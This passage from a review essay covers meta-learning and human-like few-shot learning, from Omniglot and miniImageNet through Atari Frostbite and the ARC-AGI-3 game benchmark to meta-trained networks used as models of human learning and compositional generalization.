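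Image generators have also improved at drawing from one example. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) compares several kinds of generator on quick sketches of everyday objects. It finds that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, come closer to human drawing than two older kinds. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) uses Omniglot as well as sketches, but holds back only three characters from each alphabet for testing. Its systems were trained on the rest of every test alphabet, whereas those in the original challenge were not.

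### Learning to learn, or learning good features?

Many researchers moved on to photographs. A popular test, miniImageNet, uses 100 classes of object from ImageNet, with 600 pictures of each. The system trains on some of these classes, then has to sort pictures into five new classes after seeing one or five examples of each. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

Meta-learning methods did well on this test, but it was unclear why. MAML's network might change substantially in its few gradient steps on a new task, or its starting weights might already contain features, such as detectors for fur or wheels, that suit new classes with little change.

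Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by restricting which parts of the network could adapt. The earlier layers compute a picture's features, and the last layer uses them to assign the picture to a class. In one version, only the last layer adapted to each task, in both training and testing. In another, nothing adapted during testing, and the researchers removed the last layer and compared each new picture's features with those of the examples.

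| What adapted to the new classes | Correct with one example | Correct with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the last layer | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |

The features also changed very little during ordinary MAML's adaptation steps. Raghu and colleagues concluded that MAML worked mainly by reusing features. In practice it worked much like a prototypical network, which keeps its weights fixed by design.

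If good features are enough, a network might not need to practise few-shot learning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, trained a network in the ordinary way to recognise all the training classes at once. For each new task, they froze it and trained only a new final layer on the few examples. They compared this baseline with four meta-learning methods, using the same networks, and found that the differences in performance shrank as the networks got deeper.

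The baseline was also more accurate when the test images showed a different subject from the training images. When networks trained on miniImageNet were tested on classifying bird species from five examples of each, the baseline got about 66% right, compared with 62% for prototypical networks and 51% for MAML.

*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result with a stronger network. Ordinary training followed by a simple classifier scored 62.0% on miniImageNet with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method, scored 62.6% and 78.6%. Training a new network to imitate the first raised the simple method's scores to 64.8% and 82.1%.

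Features from earlier tasks did help the networks with new ones, so these experiments do not show that the networks had failed to learn to learn. But they undermine the idea that a machine must practise learning, one small task after another, to get this benefit.

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) later did the reverse of what Raghu and colleagues had done. It froze the last layer during adaptation so that the features had to change, and the network did better than MAML, especially on unfamiliar kinds of image. MAML therefore relied on feature reuse because of how it trained the network, and a network can learn to adapt its features usefully.

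Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?*, compared ordinary training with MAML on 21 benchmarks, using the same network for both. On average, ordinary training did better when the data were less varied and MAML did better when they were more varied, but the average difference was small (less than 0.2 standard deviations).

Training on more background data brought larger gains. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and gave it prototypical training. It got more than 90% right on miniImageNet with one example per class. Some of this advantage may come from overlap, because miniImageNet's test images also come from ImageNet.

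The criticism applies less to recurrent networks and other systems that process a task's examples in sequence. Irie and Lake note that MAML's slow loop learns only the starting point, while the slow loop in these systems learns the entire learning procedure. They report that such systems often do better when the underlying network is powerful enough.

### What these scores can show about people

Benchmarks can show that a certain kind of experience is enough for a certain kind of learner. BPL needed only five alphabets to match people at recognising characters, so a person with similar assumptions about strokes would not need more. This does not show that people have such assumptions, because systems that work quite differently can also recognise characters well. The Siamese network, like BPL, did far better than chance, and Polis and Ilin's network recognises characters better than people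 do but cannot draw them.

Even BPL, which resembles people more closely, captures less of a character's structure than they do. Lake and colleagues note that it does not represent symmetry, parallel lines, or the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional.

The benchmarks also provide better evidence of learning to learn in machines than in people. Prototypical networks' error rate fell from 30.1% to 13.7% when they were trained on thirty background alphabets instead of five, so earlier tasks helped with new ones. The 2015 experiment did not test whether people who read four scripts are better at a fifth than people who read one.

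Some human skill with characters does not seem to depend on knowing the script. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people judged whether one character was a rotated copy of another. They made no errors, and took only slightly longer with Malayalam (2.9 seconds) than with printed Latin letters (2.3 seconds). The paper also reports failures on this task by vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. But because everyone got a perfect score, the test cannot show where people's skill comes from.

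Children would be better to test, because researchers could follow them as they gain experience with writing. Lake and colleagues proposed comparing versions of BPL that had learned from different numbers of alphabets with children at different stages of learning to write. They also suggested giving the one-shot test to infants who have not yet begun to scribble.

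## Contests between people and machines at new games

Someone learning a new video game has to find out what the objects do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it. Lake and colleagues chose the 1983 Atari game *Frostbite* as their second challenge for machines, after handwritten characters. The player builds an igloo by jumping onto drifting ice floes. Each jump onto a white floe adds one piece and turns the floe blue. Fish earn extra points, birds and cold water are deadly, and the player has to reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

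### 924 hours of Frostbite

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score alone. For each possible action, the network estimates how many points it will lead to in the long run, and training corrects the estimates as points come in. DQN reached human level or better on 29 of the games.

It did badly at Frostbite. The human standard was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN played for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long, and also went over each frame about eight more times from memory. It still scored less than 10% of what the tester did. An improved version did much better in the end, but it learned slowly:

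| Hours of play | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 3.5% |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |
| 924 | 83% |

Random play would score about 1.5%, so the program had learned very little in the time the tester had spent practising.

Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The tester had averaged 4,335 over 30 rounds. The trial was informal, both players had a stake in the result, and it compares single good rounds with an average. But even much lower scores would have left people far ahead of DQN.

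Lake and colleagues also list new goals that someone who knows the game could pursue immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, or barely beating a friend. DQN would need retraining for each, because it has learned which actions earn points, not how the game works.

DQN learned each game from scratch, so its failure does not show how much a machine could gain from earlier games. Actor-Mimic had been trained on 13 other Atari games, but it still needed hours on a new one, while people needed minutes.

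### What players know beforehand

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed depends on knowledge they bring to a game. They built a small platform game and changed how it looked without changing how it worked. When they redrew the textures, people took about twice as long to finish, while a reinforcement learning program did about equally well on both versions. Other versions hid which things were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. In the hardest version, people's average time rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20.

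The most useful knowledge was very general. People expect the screen to contain objects and expect things that look the same to behave the same. Knowing that a particular picture stood for a ladder, for example, mattered less. The experiment cannot show where this knowledge came from.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA knowledge of this kind in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Tenenbaum and Gershman, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, were among those colleagues. EMPA describes a game as a set of rules about the kinds of object in it, how each kind moves, and what happens when two objects touch. It uses Bayesian inference to find the rules that best fit what it has seen. It seeks out contacts whose results it cannot yet predict, and plans by simulating the game in advance. On 90 simple games in the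 style of Atari, it learned within minutes, about as quickly as people did.

EMPA is good evidence that the right prior knowledge is enough for a program to learn new games as quickly as people do. It is weaker evidence about learning to learn, because the researchers supplied that knowledge. They also gave the program a list of the objects on the screen and wrote the games in a description language close to the one EMPA uses for its rules, so its built-in assumptions suited these games unusually well.

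### Two hours of Atari

Other programs learned far faster than DQN without such knowledge. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, about as much as the human tester had, its median score was slightly above the human level. The program in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reached human level on average with the same amount of play and no planning. It used a larger network that trained more often on the same experience.

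Both programs began each game with no experience of any other, so DQN's need for 500 times as much practice came largely from its inefficient use of experience. The size of that gap is therefore a poor measure of how much people gain from what they already know, and it does not prove that fast learning requires intuitive physics or earlier games.

The argument that people learn faster than machines still holds in a narrower form. People's clearest advantage was in the first few minutes of a new game, when a player has hardly any data and depends most on prior knowledge. Two hours is a long time for a person to practice a game. Ullman and Tenenbaum needed less than 20 minutes to beat the tester's score at Frostbite, where EfficientZero stayed far below the human score. Although the programs started afresh on each game, researchers had spent years improving their methods on these same Atari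 games.

### Games without instructions

A test launched in March 2026 focuses on those first minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation set up its own small studio to make the test's 135 games.

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is an easy introduction to how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

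The designers assume only that players know about objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that act on purpose, which is close to the "start-up software" that Lake and colleagues attributed to infants. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games different from existing ones and from one another. To check for overlap between games, they wrote programs to solve pairs of them. Two games were probably too similar if one program for both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Twenty-five games are public, and the other 110 are private, harder, and use mostly different mechanics.

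The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people played each game, all for the first time, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but individual players do much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in only 145 (42%) of them. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 12 finished another.

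### Counting actions

The test scores action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs to solve a new game compared with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a player can think for any length of time between them. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the player takes *a*, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The score is the square of the ratio of baseline actions to the player's actions, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%. Blind trial and error therefore earns almost no credit.

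Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A player who finishes only the first level, using three times as many actions as the baseline, scores 1/9 × 1/15, or about 0.7%. The total score is the average over all the games.

Soon after the launch, the foundation changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player among those who finished the level. It did so because one level turned out to have an early choice that could rule out the shortest route through no fault of the player.

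The change can greatly raise a good player's score. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 33, 36, 40, 50 and 70 actions. The old baseline would be 22, and the new one would be 33 because the foundation takes the higher of the two middle values. A machine that needed 33 actions would have scored 44% before the change and 100% after it. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point, but models at the time finished hardly any levels. However, the median leaves out everyone who gave up, so on a hard level it describes only the few people who succeeded, who are probably better than the typical player.

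The foundation also began to give up to 115% for a single level, so that one bad level would no longer ruin the score of an otherwise excellent game. The formula in the paper allows more, since 1.15 squared is about 132%. A player can score 100% without matching the median player on every level, although ARC Prize explains the score that way. In a five-level game, for example, a player who scores 115% on the other four levels could take 40% more actions than the baseline on the third and still score 100%.

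### From under 1% to 100%

The leading language models did very badly at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%.

Prior experience caused part of the trouble. Two months later, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. This is interference, as when a hearts player tries to lose tricks at bridge.

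Success could also mislead the models. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter there, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model kept clicking on targets until the run failed.

Memory was another part of the problem. Language models that reason write out private working before each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the foundation's software deleted this working after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew long. The model had to make sense of the game again on each turn, using only its past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the private working and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the score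 of its GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

Chollet largely accepted the finding, despite the company's obvious interest in it. According to The Decoder, he considered settings fair if they were available to every customer, were not made for this test, and the tester reported both the settings and the cost.

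The foundation therefore tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in the set-up that preserves its reasoning between steps. Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

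At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. That margin suggests it would often have beaten the old baseline too, although ARC Prize reports only the comparison with the median. The foundation had expected that machines able to solve the games would still need more exploration than people. Instead, leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

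TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the private games in the standard set-up. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain in under two months.

Other models have caught up since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's results of 4 December, with scores for several models in both set-ups. The table also includes earlier scores and a 97.7% score for Claude Fable 5.2 from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page does not specify the set-up, but the score is far above the model's standard score.

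| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models still score near the bottom. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Both do well on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test, in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of pictures.

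The foundation also runs a competition in which programs must work offline on limited hardware. The winner in 2026 scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an openly available language model on a single graphics card. This entry tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The model's weights don't change during play, so everything the entry learns about a game is in those files and in the model's input.

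### The head start changes sides

In 2016, a reviewer complained that people had years of experience before they played Frostbite, while DQN had none. The same complaint now applies in reverse. Before playing these games, GPT-6 Astra had trained on far more text than any person could read, much of it presumably about games, puzzles and programming. The people who set the baseline were members of the public with no special preparation.

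The conditions also favoured the machine in ways that have little to do with learning. A model gets the exact contents of every cell as text, and in the better set-up it keeps a long record of its own reasoning. The participants had no scratch pad, and staff asked them to finish after about 20 minutes. They earned the $5 bonus for solving a game, however many actions they took, so many may not have tried to use few. The models had no information about how the test would score them either. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

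Keeping games private stops a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar games, which *ARC-AGI-3* treats as a form of overfitting. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model used that test's private numbering of colours in its reasoning, though nothing in its instructions mentioned the numbering. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC material. Partly for this reason, it made the new test's private games unlike the public ones. But AI companies rarely publish what their models were trained on, so outsiders can't tell how new the private games were to Astra.

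The result is still important. If people learn quickly because of their earlier experience, as Lake and colleagues argue, then a machine's great deal of experience is not a reason to dismiss its performance. People and machines now do similar things in the first minutes of a new game, and the best machines are ahead when measured by number of actions. However, they still need very different amounts of earlier experience to reach that point.

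Astra's notes also bear on the suggestion by Lake and colleagues that machines might first need representations made of reusable parts and causes before they could learn to learn. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down objects, positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, which was close to algebra. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to get through a maze, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. This closely resembles the causal model of a game that the 2016 paper described. No designer had written such a model into Astra, which supports the researchers who expected networks to acquire this kind of structure through training.

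It is less clear what kind of training produced this ability. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in May and Astra 62.7% in September, both in the standard set-up. Practice on a wide range of tasks could explain the difference, but so could a larger network or a better way of taking notes. The results show that a system with a vast amount of earlier training can learn a new game very efficiently, but not how much of this ability came from training on many different tasks.

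### From one game to the next

ARC-AGI-3 rewards transfer within a game, because the later levels depend on what a player learned in the earlier ones and count most toward the score. But it scores each game separately, and a model starts each one with the same weights and no notes from previous games. There is therefore no reason to expect the order of the 55 private games to affect Astra's result. This means the contest cannot show whether playing earlier games makes later ones easier for a machine.

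The sessions for testing people came closer to such an experiment. Participants played about nine unfamiliar games in a row, much as Harlow's monkeys went from one pair of objects to the next. After a game or two, they might have learned to press every key once, treat the first level as a lesson and look for something to match or reach. Comparing how people did on their first and ninth games, with the order varied from person to person, would test this, but *ARC-AGI-3* pools the attempts from all points in the session.

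Any gain would probably be modest, because the designers worked hard to give the games little in common. That helps to measure how a player copes with something new, but it removes most of what a player could carry over. To test learning to learn, people and machines would need to play families of related games in sequence, with scores based on how quickly their performance improved from one game to the next. They would also need to replay the early games at the end. Participants in San Francisco had one attempt at each game, so nobody found out whether learning the ninth game had made them worse at the first.

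## Neural networks trained across tasks as models of human learning

Researchers in meta-learning cite human learning as a reason to train machines on many tasks, and psychologists now use the resulting networks to explain how people learn. A good model of human learning does worse on the problems people find hard and makes the same kinds of mistakes they do, so a network that never makes a mistake is a poor model.

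Researchers train a network on many tasks of one kind, then freeze its weights so that it can learn only through changes in its activity. They give it a task that people did in an experiment, with the same examples, and compare its answers with people's.

Some comparisons look only for an overall pattern, such as which problems take longest to learn. Stricter ones go trial by trial. The model gives a probability to each answer a person might give, and its score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the answers people chose:

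$$\text{score} = \sum_t \ln P(\text{answer on trial } t \mid \text{what the person had seen by then}).$$

Suppose a person gives three answers. A model that assigned them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 scores −1.02, while a model that assigned each of them 0.5 scores −2.08. The score closer to zero is better. Researchers usually hold back some people or problems for this test, because a flexible model can fit almost any answers it was trained on.

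### Harlow's problems on a screen

In an early test, Wang and colleagues adapted Harlow's experiment with monkeys for a recurrent network similar to the one that had learned to play slot machines. The network had to look at a cross in the centre of a simulated screen, and then two photographs appeared, one on each side. Turning towards the correct photograph earned a point, and turning towards the other lost one. The same pair appeared for up to ten trials, swapping sides at random, and then the network got a new pair. In the final test, its weights were fixed and all the photographs were new.

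The successful networks chose correctly on every trial from the second onwards, keeping their first choice if it was rewarded and switching if it was not. They also solved a harder version in which only one photograph came back on each trial, paired with a different one every time. The returning photograph could be the one to choose or the one to avoid.

These results show that rewards and a long series of related problems are enough to produce a learning set. But only 43% of the networks with the best design formed one, though they differed only in their random starting points. With a simpler design, 26% did. The networks that succeeded had trained on at least 100,000 problems by then, while Harlow's monkeys had 344. Part of that gap is understandable, since the networks also had to learn to see and to aim their gaze.

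Unlike the monkeys, the networks could not remember earlier problems in the final test, because the researchers cleared their internal state before each new problem. The simulation therefore models how monkeys learned to solve new problems, but not how they remembered old ones.

### A proposal about the brain

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) developed the idea into a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. In the standard account of learning from reward, the brain chemical dopamine signals how much better or worse a reward is than the animal expected, and this signal gradually strengthens or weakens the connections between neurons that led to the action. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suggest that it has its own learning process. Its neurons track recent choices and rewards and update the value of each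 option from trial to trial.

Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine drives a slow learning process, which adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex over many related tasks. In their account, this trains the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly within a single task through changes in its activity, without needing its connections to change.

One test of the theory used a gambling experiment by Behrens and colleagues, in which the chances of winning were steady in some periods and changed often in others. People revised their estimates faster in the changeable periods, when old results were a poor guide. A network trained on both kinds of period did the same, although its weights were frozen. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the game was. In another simulation, units in the network stored the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options, as neurons in monkeys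 do.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same broad patterns in the network and in the animals, and did not try to fit the data closely. Their network also leaves out most of the brain's anatomy.

Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024) describe a more direct test in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*. Researchers blocked changes to the connections in part of rodents' prefrontal cortex while the animals practised a series of choice problems. The animals then coped less well when the pattern of rewards changed. The theory predicts this result, which places the slow loop within an animal's lifetime.

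The same review reports that networks failed at a game in which the player can either watch a slot machine's result without earning anything or bet without seeing the result. Sometimes the game replaces the player's choice with a random one. If it does so every time, watching is pointless because the player can't use what it learns. Networks trained across many versions of this game did not adjust to how much control they had. They learned to do so, and behaved much like people, only when the researchers also trained them to predict their degree of control. So practice with rewards on related tasks is not always enough.

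### Networks as Bayesian learners

Binz and colleagues made a more general claim in 2023, that training across tasks can produce a learner that does what a Bayesian model does. In their insect example, a network's predictions came to match those of Bayes' rule. The reason is that training rewards the guess with the smallest average error. If *x* stands for the three measured insects and *y* for the length of the next one, that guess is

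$$\arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x].$$

The right-hand side is the average of the possible next lengths, weighted by how probable each is given those measurements. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the prior matches the mixture of species in training.

Training a network across tasks is useful because a Bayesian model often has to add up the predictions of a huge number of hypotheses, which can take too long to calculate. A network needs only example tasks to train on, and once trained it answers immediately. With enough examples, the researcher may not even have to write down the probabilities.

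One objection is that the match is exact only if training finds the best possible network. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network did worse than the optimal strategy, and more than half of their networks failed to master Harlow's task. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, mention another objection, which Goodale and other colleagues raised in 2025. MAML, which learns good starting weights, may give a network a useful mechanism, such as a way of counting, instead of particular prior probabilities. The network would then do well on tasks that involve counting without having learned which of them are common.

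*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) tested what a network learns from its training tasks. Players saw a grid of 49 covered tiles and had to uncover all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, simple rules had placed the red tiles in chains, trees or loops. A chain grows by one tile at each end and has a 50% chance of stopping after each step. A player who knows this, and has found a red tile to the left of the starting one, can be certain that the tile to the right is red too. The next tile along has a 50% chance of being red.

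Kumar and colleagues then made a second set of boards that looked statistically similar but did not come from the rules. They trained a network on the first set to predict each tile's colour from all the others, and used its predictions to generate the new boards. The two sets did not differ measurably in the number of red tiles or in how often neighbouring tiles matched.

Fifty people each played 24 boards from one of the sets, with no training. They did better on the boards with rules, where they uncovered fewer blue tiles. Recurrent networks, each trained for a million games on one kind of board, did better on the boards without rules. People did better than these networks on both sets. When the researchers changed the network's design to favour patterns among neighbouring tiles, it did better than people on the boards without rules but still did worse on the boards with rules.

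People's choices within a game also suggested that they were using the rules. On the boards with rules, people found red tiles more reliably in the second half of a game, once they could tell which shape they were uncovering, while the networks became less reliable. The networks' overall scores were respectable, so a researcher who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the networks had learned the rules.

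Training a network on tasks with a certain structure does not guarantee that it will learn that structure, because the network's design also affects what it learns easily. Kumar and colleagues make this point without claiming that networks can never learn such structure. This complicates the claim that training across tasks gives a network the prior that the tasks contain.

### New words in new combinations

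Someone who learns the verb "skip" immediately understands "skip twice" and "skip backwards". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain this. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", they reasoned, can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", because both thoughts are made of the same parts, but nothing in a network guarantees that it can do both.

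Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to answer this challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They taught 25 people an invented language in which words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. If "dax" means red, "zup" means yellow and "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, then "dax blicket zup" means red, yellow, red. After 14 examples, people had to work out ten new phrases. They were right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had seen.

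People's mistakes followed patterns. Many gave one circle for each word, as if no word could be an instruction, or kept the colours in the order of the words when the rule reversed that order.

Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of such languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, the network got some examples and had to answer a new phrase. They also trained it to make mistakes as people do, by including errors like people's in some of the target answers, at roughly the rates people had made them.

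| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct on longer answers | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from letting the best of the trained networks vary its answers, as people do. When Lake and Baroni took its most probable answers instead, it got everything right. It also predicted fairly well which phrases people would find hard.

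The network explained people's answers about as well as a rule-based model that made the same kinds of mistakes. In the trial-by-trial comparison, the network scored −358.1 and the rule-based model scored −357.2. The network did much better in a second experiment, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of phrases without seeing any examples. It had been trained on some of those people's guesses, and it could pick up patterns that nobody had written into the rules.

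*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports another human pattern in a network trained across tasks. The network did better when examples were grouped by rule than when they were mixed, as people did in Flesch and colleagues' experiment with gardens.

### Does the old challenge still stand?

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Lake and Baroni have not met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why anyone who understands one of the sentences about Ann, Bill and Claire also understands the other. A network that happens to handle both sentences does not explain this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave as if it combined parts.

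Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the network's behaviour on 100 new phrases in the same kind of language, changing which words stood for which colours. They used the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. It got 51 of the phrases right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

The network could interpret "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice" but often not "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", which should give three yellows and then red, yellow, red. (The English words stand for invented ones.) It got the second phrase right for only 46% of the assignments. The figure was 16% when yellow was the new colour, as in this example, and 62% when it was green. Also varying the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised the overall figure to 64%.

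The network was trained on instructions that repeated a colour two to eight times. It could not learn an instruction that repeated a colour nine times, or one that left the colour unchanged. When the researchers left fourfold repetition out of training, the network could not reliably learn that either.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give these new phrases to people, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. Griffiths and colleagues, however, had argued earlier that people also depart from strict rules, so a network that sometimes breaks them may be a better account of human thinking than a system that never does. Both could be right, since a network can be a good model of the answers that 25 people gave to ten phrases, but no one has observed people failing to repeat a colour nine times.

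The network's failures matter more for learning to learn. After practising on about 100,000 invented languages, it still could not extend its skill even slightly beyond them. Most people worked out the phrases from a few examples, without having practised on any such languages. The network's failure fits the training studies with people, in which practice mainly helps on similar tasks. People's success suggests that whatever gave them this ability was more varied than the network's training.

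### Tasks written by a language model

Most of these networks learned from tasks that researchers had designed, so a good match with people may depend on a lucky choice of tasks. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to write the tasks, reasoning that a model trained on an enormous amount of text should roughly reflect which problems people meet.

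The language model first named things to predict, such as a person's weight from the calories they eat, and then made up numbers for them. Jagadish and colleagues collected about 10,000 such tasks, each with 20 pairs of numbers. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, mostly sloping upwards. They trained a network on these tasks, froze its weights, and compared it with people in experiments on learning such relationships. They did the same for sorting objects into categories and for choosing between two options. The study covers 15 experiments in all.

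The network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones and steady trends more easily than cycles, as people do. It also matched people's order of difficulty for six kinds of category that Shepard and colleagues studied in 1961. People learn most easily when a single feature decides the category (such as all black objects belonging together) and least easily when they must memorise each object.

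| Comparison | Network trained on generated tasks | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared gap from people's estimates between known points | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| The same, beyond the known points | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Average squared gap from people's errors on Shepard's categories | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Estimated share of people it explains best, Shepard's categories | 43% | 41% |
| The same, another category experiment | 32% | 24% |

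The first three rows compare the new network with one trained on tasks from a hand-written prior. These comparisons are the most informative because they suggest that the choice of training tasks matters. The fourth row compares it with an older Bayesian model, and the gap is too small to prefer either. The fifth uses a model that compares each new object with remembered ones. The new network was well ahead in two experiments on decisions, where it best explained an estimated 73% and 63% of people.

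Jagadish and colleagues conclude that adapting to the tasks of everyday life is enough to explain much of human learning and decision making. But the language model that generated the training tasks learned from what people write, and people may write more about rising straight lines because they already find them natural. The tasks could then contain the bias that the network is supposed to explain. Jagadish and colleagues partly address this by comparing the tasks with real datasets, which they found to be similar, and they acknowledge that human limitations may be built into the text.

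### Bayesian models tuned on people

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) first train a network on made-up tasks drawn from a Bayesian model until it gives nearly the same answers as the model. They then train it on people's answers, which lets it depart from the Bayesian model, and keep the version that best predicts answers they held back for checking.

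One of their four tests is a game in which a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and players guess which others it might produce. Suppose the program has produced 66 and 78. The Bayesian model assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers its rule allows, so a narrow rule that fits is more probable than a broad one. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100, and 50 even numbers. The odds in favour of "multiples of 6" are therefore

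$$\left(\frac{1/16}{1/50}\right)^2 \approx 10$$

to one, before any difference in the prior. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People mostly missed the first rule or found it less convincing. After training on human answers, the network's predictions gave "even numbers" a weight of 0.46.

The hybrid network's predictions for problems it had not seen correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who accepted each number, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on human answers. The hybrid also made the best predictions in the other three tests, on logical rules, Shepard's categories and Lake and Baroni's invented language. In the first three tests, the second stage made the network favour simpler rules than the Bayesian model did.

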